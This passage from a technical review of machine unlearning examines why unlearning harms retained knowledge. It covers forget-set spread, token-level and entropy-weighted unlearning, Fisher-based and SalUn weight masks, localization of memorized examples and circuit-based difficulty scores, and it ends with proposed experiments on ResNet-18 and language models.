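Pruning is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the correlation. But it changes the spread, content and size of the forget set, and the random subset controls only for size. A question far from the rest of its topic may be close to something the model should keep, in which case dropping it would reduce the damage even if spread didn't matter. A stricter test would compare forget sets of the same size and similar content that differ only in spread.

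Two other outlier detectors gave weaker results. With gradient ascent, they raised the area for utility to 0.366 and 0.358, but the area for related questions was slightly below its value for the full set. The benefit may therefore depend on which outliers the detector picks.

### Why confidence and gradients predicted so little

The model's confidence in the forget set had a correlation of −0.021 with the drop in utility. Gradient similarity had a correlation of −0.020 with the drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. These near-zero correlations don't fit simple gradient explanations, which predict more damage when the model has low confidence in the forget set, because the gradients should then be longer, and when those gradients point the same way as the gradients of the data to be kept.

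One possible reason is that ten epochs of ascent erase the initial differences in confidence. Once the model has forgotten an answer, the residual is close to 1 however confident it was before. Averaging over a topic can also hide a few questions with very long gradients. In Counterfact, the team used only questions that the model already answered correctly, which limits how much confidence can vary.

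The gradient comparison has different problems. It used MMLU, whereas the correlation with variance used utility. If MMLU scores barely fell for any topic, gradient similarity had little to predict. Timing may matter too, because the dot product that Kim and colleagues use to estimate side effects describes only one small step from the current weights. A cosine similarity would also ignore the gradients' lengths.

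Finally, Patil and colleagues changed only a small adapter in layer 7, and gradients computed over the whole network might not predict the effect of such a restricted update well. The null results therefore don't refute the one-step calculation, but they are evidence against using starting confidence or gradient similarity to predict the damage from a long unlearning run.

Variance could matter for a reason these measures don't capture, though nobody has tested it directly. Suppressing a scattered set of answers may require changing the weights in many directions, each of which affects other facts, while a few shared changes may be enough for a compact set.

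### A larger study with a different result

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, with ten sets for each of ten topics, and made two language models unlearn them with fixed settings. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After unlearning by gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's perplexity was 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages from the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics.

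They then tried to predict the damage from the texts alone. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the forget set and the test passages. Damage was greater when the two sets were closer, which supports the overlap explanation, although distance alone predicted the damage less accurately than the full set of features for two of the three unlearning methods.

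It is still unclear how the spread of a forget set affects the damage from unlearning. Su and colleagues found more damage when the passages in a forget set resembled one another, which seems to contradict Patil and colleagues. But Su and colleagues divided the damage by the amount of forgetting achieved, and they took their embeddings from a separate model. Their regression also contains many overlapping features, which makes the sign of any one coefficient unreliable. For example, variation in passage length has a positive coefficient when measured in characters and a negative one when measured in words.

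### Words that didn't need forgetting

An image classifier predicts one label per image, but a language model predicts every token of an answer. Most of those tokens contain nothing specific to the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would still predict "the" in the right places, so unlearning overshoots if it makes such words less likely.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, tested how much of the damage this explains. When they used NPO to make a model unlearn 5 percent of the invented authors in TOFU, its utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They then had ChatGPT mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74 percent, because the model also forgot the general words. Training the model on the general words during unlearning slowed the decline.

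Selecting which words to unlearn didn't remove the need to train on the retain set either. On a benchmark of news articles, the original model scored 54.6 on questions about the retained articles and a retrained model scored 55.3. Gradient ascent, NPO and the team's word-level method all scored zero without retain-set training. Adding it raised NPO's score to 42.4 and the word-level method's to 43.7.

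*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy tends to be high for names and other specific content and low for function words. The table shows how much utility Llama-3.2-1B lost on TOFU relative to the original model. All the unlearning methods also trained on the retain set.

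| Authors forgotten | Retraining | Gradient ascent | NPO | Entropy-weighted ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 7.3% | 7.2% |

Lost information explains little of this, since retraining lowered utility by at most 1.1 percent. Retrained models gave the informative tokens an average probability of about 0.4. Plain ascent forgot too little when removing 10 percent of the authors, leaving the probability at 0.58, and too much with the smaller forget sets, leaving it at 0.31 and 0.34. Entropy weighting stayed within 5 percent of the retrained value. But on the larger Llama 2-7B, it lost more utility than plain ascent, an average of 2.3 percent compared with 1.6 percent, though it forgot more successfully.

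The shape of the loss matters as much as the choice of tokens. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) scored methods by how much they forgot minus the damage to retained answers. Gradient ascent on correctly labeled tokens scored 39.5. A loss whose gradient shrinks as a token becomes unlikely scored 41.5 without any labels, and combining the two scored 86.2. These scores come from single runs, but they agree with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that picking the right words isn't enough.

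Yüce and colleagues also trained the model to find the tokens itself, by looking for those it can suppress without harming the retain set. This method scored 78.1. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) selects tokens with two assistant models, and *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) selects them by masking tokens. Both report that this preserves utility better than unlearning whole texts.

### Weighting examples by their distance from the retain set

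*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou et al., 2025) unlearns every example in the forget set but gives more weight to those whose embeddings are less similar to the average of the retain set. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its formula and reasoning both support this reading.) A retrained model would probably still answer a question that resembles the retained ones, so that question needs little unlearning.

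This method and outlier pruning measure distance from different centers, so they can treat an example the same way even though one looks like the reverse of the other. Both would reduce the influence of an example that lies far from the rest of the forget set and close to the retain set.

Liu and colleagues also have another language model predict how a model that was not trained on the data would answer, and use the prediction to limit the forgetting. They added both parts to a combination of NPO and retain-set training, and made Llama 2-7B forget 5 percent of the TOFU authors. Utility rose from 0.591 to 0.620, close to the retrained model's 0.625. Forget quality, a p-value that is high when the outputs resemble a retrained model's, rose from below 0.001 to 0.96. When they used plain gradient ascent on 10 percent of the authors, however, utility was zero with or without the additions.

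### A topic is not a list of training examples

TOFU makes these comparisons possible because researchers first train the model on the invented biographies, so they can retrain it by repeating only that short stage without the forgotten authors. Patil and colleagues instead removed facts that Llama had learned from its original training data. Nobody knows exactly which documents it learned Kyoto University's location from, and retraining it without them would be far too expensive. We therefore can't tell how much of their utility losses came from lost information and how much from overshoot.

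The right result of unlearning is also less clear. Deleting particular documents might leave a fact intact because other documents repeat it, whereas someone who asks a model to forget a topic wants the fact itself removed. For example, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found pieces of the lyrics to "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, including a computer program and a restaurant review.

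They then tried to make models stop reproducing 50 songs and books by unlearning text found through keyword search. In Llama-3.1-8B, the number of passages the model could reproduce fell by 29 percent for those works and by 51 percent for other works. Unlearning the exact target passages almost eliminated the requested text, but it also suppressed much of the other text the model could reproduce.

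Image classifiers show what a retrained model would add. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare unlearned and retrained networks one example at a time and find the largest gaps close to the forget set. For linear regression, they prove that ascent on one deleted example x_f adds an expected loss on a retained example x_q roughly proportional to

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

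beyond what retraining would cause. Su and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, with damage fading as texts became less related, but they compared each model only with its original version. A model retrained without a topic's passages would probably also predict other passages on that topic less well, so some of the damage they measured near the forget set may be lost information.

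## Do informative examples change more important weights?

An update of a given length can ruin a network or barely affect it, depending on which weights it changes. Ma and colleagues suspected that unlearning condensed images changes "more crucial parameters" than unlearning ordinary images. To distinguish this from the large-update explanation, we need to test whether an update from informative examples puts more of its change on weights the network needs for the retained data than an update of the same length from typical examples.

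### Importance, one weight at a time

The Fisher information F_i, computed on the retain set, gives every weight its own importance. If it stands in for the curvature, an update that changes each weight by d_i raises the retain loss by about

$$\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2$$

This is the curvature term of the earlier calculation without the interactions between weights. Dividing the sum by the squared length of the update gives the average importance of the weights it changes:

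$$A(d)=\frac{\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

If Ma and colleagues are right, A should be higher for informative forget sets than for typical ones.

Take an invented network with two weights, whose importances are 100 and 1. All three updates in the table have a length of 0.1.

| Change to the important weight | Change to the other weight | Average importance A | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
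| 0.10 | 0 | 100 | 0.500 |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 36.6 | 0.183 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.005 |

The harm varies by a factor of 100. An update that changed only the unimportant weight would have to be ten times as long to do as much harm as one that changed only the important weight.

In an extreme case, changing one weight can ruin a classifier. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to the raw score of each class. Raising the bias for "cat" far enough makes the network label every image a cat, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 10 percent. So unlearning could hurt accuracy by changing important weights, but this example doesn't show whether it ever does.

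### What separate scores miss

Weights also affect one another. Suppose two weights carry nearly the same signal to the next layer, so that the output depends mostly on their sum. The Hessian might then be

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&10\end{pmatrix}$$

Each weight has an importance of 10, so the formula with separate scores predicts that any update of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05. If the update raises both weights equally, the loss actually rises by 0.095. If it raises one and lowers the other by that same amount, their sum doesn't change and the loss rises by only 0.005, a nineteenth as much.

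Importance also depends on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same, but the Fisher information of the incoming weights falls to a quarter and that of the outgoing weights quadruples.

### Shrinking weights that matter more to the forget set

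Several unlearning methods select which weights to change, so they offer some indirect evidence. Selective synaptic dampening, the method of Foster and colleagues, compares each weight's Fisher information on the forget set, F_i(F), with its Fisher information on all the training data, F_i(D). It changes a weight only if F_i(F) is more than α times as large:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\beta_i\theta_i\quad\text{if } F_i(F)>\alpha F_i(D),\qquad \beta_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(F)},\,1\right)$$

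For most of their tests with ResNet-18, Foster and colleagues set α to 10 and λ to 1. A weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set then shrinks to a twentieth of its value. They argue that zeroing every weight that matters at all to the forget set would wreck the network, because the two sets depend on many of the same weights.

To unlearn the rocket class of CIFAR-100, the method changed only 1.7 percent of the weights. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 74.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent before unlearning and 72.8 percent for the retrained model. Fisher noise, which changes all the weights, reduced that accuracy to 1.2 percent. This shows that changing a few weights can make a network forget a class without much harm to the others. The evidence for the importance scores would be stronger if the team had also tried shrinking a random 1.7 percent of the weights.

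The results for 100 random CIFAR-10 images were less reliable. Mean accuracy on the retained data was 88.7 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for the retrained model, and the standard deviation was 3.4 points. All the runs started from the same network and the method is deterministic, so the variation must come from which images the team drew.

Hard images could cause a particular problem here because the Fisher information contains squared gradients, so it grows with the square of the residual. Suppose a forget set's gradients are four times their average size for every weight. Every weight then has 16 times its usual importance, passes the threshold of 10, and shrinks to a sixteenth of its value. The network would collapse even though no weight is specific to the forget set. A milder version of this may explain some of the variation between random sets, but Foster's team didn't compare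 hard images with typical ones.

A later variant might avoid the problem. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), it divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in the same layer. This cancels any factor common to all the weights.

### Changing only weights with large gradients

SalUn, which appeared in several earlier comparisons, selects weights by the forget set alone. In the version by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, a weight may change only if its mask value m_i is 1:

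$$m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } |\partial L_F/\partial\theta_i|\ge\gamma\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

L_F is the average loss on the forget set before unlearning. The threshold γ is normally the median, so half the weights can change. The method then trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set.

When Fan's team unlearned a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10, the mask cut the overshoot from 1.4 points to 0.3. They also added the mask to three other methods. The table shows test accuracy.

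| Method | 10% forgotten, no mask | 10% forgotten, mask | 50% forgotten, no mask | 50% forgotten, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.83% | 93.93% | 91.31% | 89.29% |
| Gradient ascent | 94.01% | 94.24% | 94.34% | 88.54% |
| Influence update | 93.20% | 88.67% | 90.00% | 88.38% |
| Further training on the retain set | 94.06% | 89.89% | 94.23% | 86.56% |
| Retraining | 94.26% | – | 91.72% | – |

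The mask lowered test accuracy in six of the eight comparisons. Fan and colleagues still count it as an improvement in every case, because the masked versions came closer to the retrained model on average over four measures, two of which measure forgetting. With further training on the retain set, the error on the forgotten 10 percent was 0.6 percent without the mask and 5.3 percent with it, almost exactly the retrained model's figure. Freezing half of the weights shouldn't by itself make a network forget more, so the masked versions probably ran with more aggressive settings. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

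The network forgot too little when the mask let fewer weights change and too much when it let more change, as the large-update explanation would predict.

When Fan's team used random masks on an image-generating model, some of its pictures became noisy or distorted. Pictures made with the SalUn mask looked better. This is evidence that the choice of weights can matter, though it comes from a small selection of images.

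### Random masks in classifiers

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues reported a stricter control for classifiers in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (July 2026). They made ResNet-18 networks forget one class at a time by training with wrong labels, and varied only the mask, keeping the learning rate and number of epochs the same. They compared the SalUn mask, a random half of the weights, the half with the highest Fisher information on the forget set, and no mask.

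On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with the SalUn mask, the random mask and no mask. The team then tested whether an attacker with five example images could still recognize the class from the network's internal features. The choice of weights made no detectable difference to the attack, which succeeded on 93.2 to 93.9 percent of the images in all four versions, compared with 41.5 percent for a retrained network.

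Habbati and colleagues give two reasons for this, but their own numbers don't support either one well. They report that the last two blocks and the classifier layer contain about 92 percent of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10, so every mask acts on the same part of the network. But their mask statistics imply that these layers also contain about 94 percent of the weights, so their share of the gradient is about what their size would suggest. Within this group, the gradient is only moderately concentrated in the last block and the classifier layer, which contain about 75 percent of the network's weights and 83 percent of its squared gradient.

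They also conclude that the SalUn masks for different classes select largely the same weights, but the overlap is only slightly more than chance. By their measure, about 57 percent of the weights in one class's mask also appear in another's, compared with 50 percent for two random halves. The overlap with a mask computed from the retain set is also about 57 percent, so weights with large gradients on the forget set are only slightly more likely than others to have large gradients on the retain set.

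Another of their experiments better separates the effect of which weights change from the effect of how much they change. They froze the last block and the classifier layer, which left about a quarter of the weights free to change. The networks still stopped predicting the forgotten class, and their accuracy on the other classes matched that of the retrained models. When the team tripled the learning rate for the same weights, accuracy on the other classes of CIFAR-100 fell by 3 to 6 points. In this case, larger steps did more harm than changing different weights. However, all of these runs forgot entire classes, so they can't show whether informative examples affect different weights from typical ones.

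### When choosing weights helps

A mask may be more useful when nothing else protects the retain set. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds the SalUn mask to AMUN, a method by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues that trains on altered images. The combination consistently beat SalUn. It also beat AMUN alone when the retain set wasn't available for training, and did about as well as AMUN when it was.

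*CLUE* (2025) compares unlearning methods for language models on benchmarks of dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Five methods that select which weights to change kept much more of the model's other abilities than three that don't (gradient ascent, NPO and one other). But the methods also use different losses, so selecting weights may not be the reason.

Neither study shows that the first gradient is a good guide to which weights to change. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead learns the mask during unlearning, so that one extreme gradient doesn't determine it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about where a model stores knowledge as only one input to the choice, and allows the choice to change later.

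The conjecture concerns weights that the retained data needs, which a mask based only on the forget set ignores. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, compute a score for each weight on both sets:

$$s_i=|\theta_i\,g_i|$$

Here g_i is the weight's gradient. Rescaling a neuron's weights, as in the example above, doesn't affect this score, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. The team selects neurons whose weights score high on the forget set relative to the retain set, up to 30 percent of all weights. It then resets those weights to random values and trains them on the retain set.

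They tested this by unlearning 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images and checking accuracy on the 4,575 retained images that most resembled the forgotten ones. Across eleven settings, accuracy on these similar images consistently fell less when the weights to change were chosen using both the forget and retained sets than when they were chosen using the forget set alone. This is the best evidence here that avoiding weights important to the retained data reduces harm, which is half of the conjecture. The other half is that a larger share of the change falls on such weights when the forgotten examples are informative. Testing that would require comparing different kinds of forget set.

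### Memorized examples may depend on specialized neurons

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) come closest to such a comparison in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, though they didn't test unlearning. They mislabeled 10 percent of the training images and compared them with the rest. A network has to memorize a wrong label, so the mislabeled images resemble highly memorized examples and the rest resemble typical ones.

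In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels wrong, the mislabeled examples contributed about as much to the gradient norms as all the other examples together. The average gradients of the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period when the network memorized the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues take this to mean that learning one group harms the other. But the two groups make up the whole training set, so their gradients would nearly cancel near the end of training anyway.

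To find out how many neurons each prediction depends on, the team removed the most important ones until the prediction changed. Changing the prediction for a mislabeled image took only about a third as many removals as for a correctly labeled one. The removed neurons were spread across many layers, and the most important layers were similar for both groups.

Maini's team also trained networks in which some neurons were active only for particular training images. Switching these neurons off after training cut accuracy on mislabeled CIFAR-10 images from 99 to 3 percent, with little effect on correctly labeled ones. The training method encourages networks to store memorized examples in separate neurons, so ordinary networks may separate them less.

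Image generators show a similar pattern without special training. *Finding NeMo* (2024) examines models that reproduce some training images almost exactly when given the right prompt. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was responsible for the copying. For two thirds of the copied images, five or fewer neurons were responsible. Blocking these neurons hardly changed the quality of other images.

This evidence points against the conjecture for highly memorized examples. If a memorized example depends on a few neurons that other examples barely use, changing only those neurons should do little harm. But gradient ascent changes other neurons too, and the mislabeled images' large gradients affected every layer. Condensed images might behave differently, since they are meant to represent features that whole classes share.

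### Predicting difficulty from a model's internal pathways

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, study circuits in language models instead of single weights. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most to a prediction. The researchers estimate how much a connection matters from how the output would change if that connection carried a different signal.

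They start with an optimization algorithm that finds one group of examples whose loss rises easily during unlearning and another whose loss stays low. The circuits of these groups serve as references. If s_E is the similarity of an example's circuit to the easy reference and s_H its similarity to the hard one, the difficulty score is

$$\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

An example with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 would score 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, which puts it closer to the easy end.

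Cheng's team used the score to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU and from MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings they used to train recommendation models. The table shows averages over several unlearning methods. Higher numbers are better.

| | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgetting | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |
| TOFU, retained data | 68.0 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| TOFU, general knowledge | 75.3 | 75.5 | 73.1 |
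| Recommendations with GPT-2, forgetting | 83.5 | 76.6 | 56.2 |
| Recommendations with GPT-2, retained data | 80.9 | 69.2 | 53.3 |

The score separates easy-to-erase sets from hard-to-erase ones, but on TOFU it is much less useful for predicting harm. Performance on the retained data was 79.3 before unlearning and fell by 11.3 points with the easy set and 15.0 points with the hard one. The difference in harm was much larger with recommendations. The table doesn't include retrained models, so some of that difference could come from losing the information in the erased data.

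Finding the reference groups requires unlearning runs, although the team describes the score as a prediction made before unlearning. The paper also compares whole sets and gives no correlation between the score and the outcome for individual examples. Scores computed with two unlearning losses had a correlation of 0.76, which shows that the measure is fairly stable but not that it is accurate.

The model relied more on connections near the input for easy examples and more on connections near the output for hard ones. A direct connection from one late layer to the output appeared in 36 percent of the hard circuits and 20 percent of the easy ones. But the circuits don't show whether the model also needs these connections for the retained data. A high score could mean either that the example shares its pathway with the retained data or that its own pathway is hard to disrupt.

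### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares informative and typical forget sets by how important the changed weights are to the retained data. Researchers could do this with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They would take forget sets of equal size, each made of random, highly memorized or condensed images, compute an unlearning update for each set, and rescale the updates to the same length. They would compare the average importance A of the changed weights and the accuracy of the resulting networks, with retrained models as the standard. If the update for the condensed images still did much more damage than the others, update length couldn't fully explain the difference.

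Swapping masks would show whether the choice of weights is responsible for the larger drop in accuracy. The researchers could restrict the condensed images' update to the weights that the random images change most, and restrict the random images' update to the weights that the condensed images change most, again keeping the updates at equal length. They would need random masks of the same size as a control.

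Researchers could also test whether the damage comes from changing important individual weights or from changing weights in harmful combinations. They could keep the size of each weight's change but flip its sign at random, which leaves A exactly the same and removes any coordination between the changes. Any damage that remained would come from the importance of the individual weights. If most of the damage disappeared, the direction of the update would be the better explanation. Measuring the full curvature along each update would provide a check, and it takes only about as much compute as a few extra gradients because it doesn't require the whole Hessian.

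This question could also be tested in language models where the relevant weights are known in advance. *LACUNA* (2026) trains personal information about each group of invented people into a separate 5 percent of a model's weights and freezes the rest. Weights scattered at random stored the information about as well as whole attention heads and neurons did. If researchers stored typical and unusual facts this way, they could measure how much of an unlearning update changes the weights that hold the facts to be forgotten and how much changes those that hold the facts to be retained.
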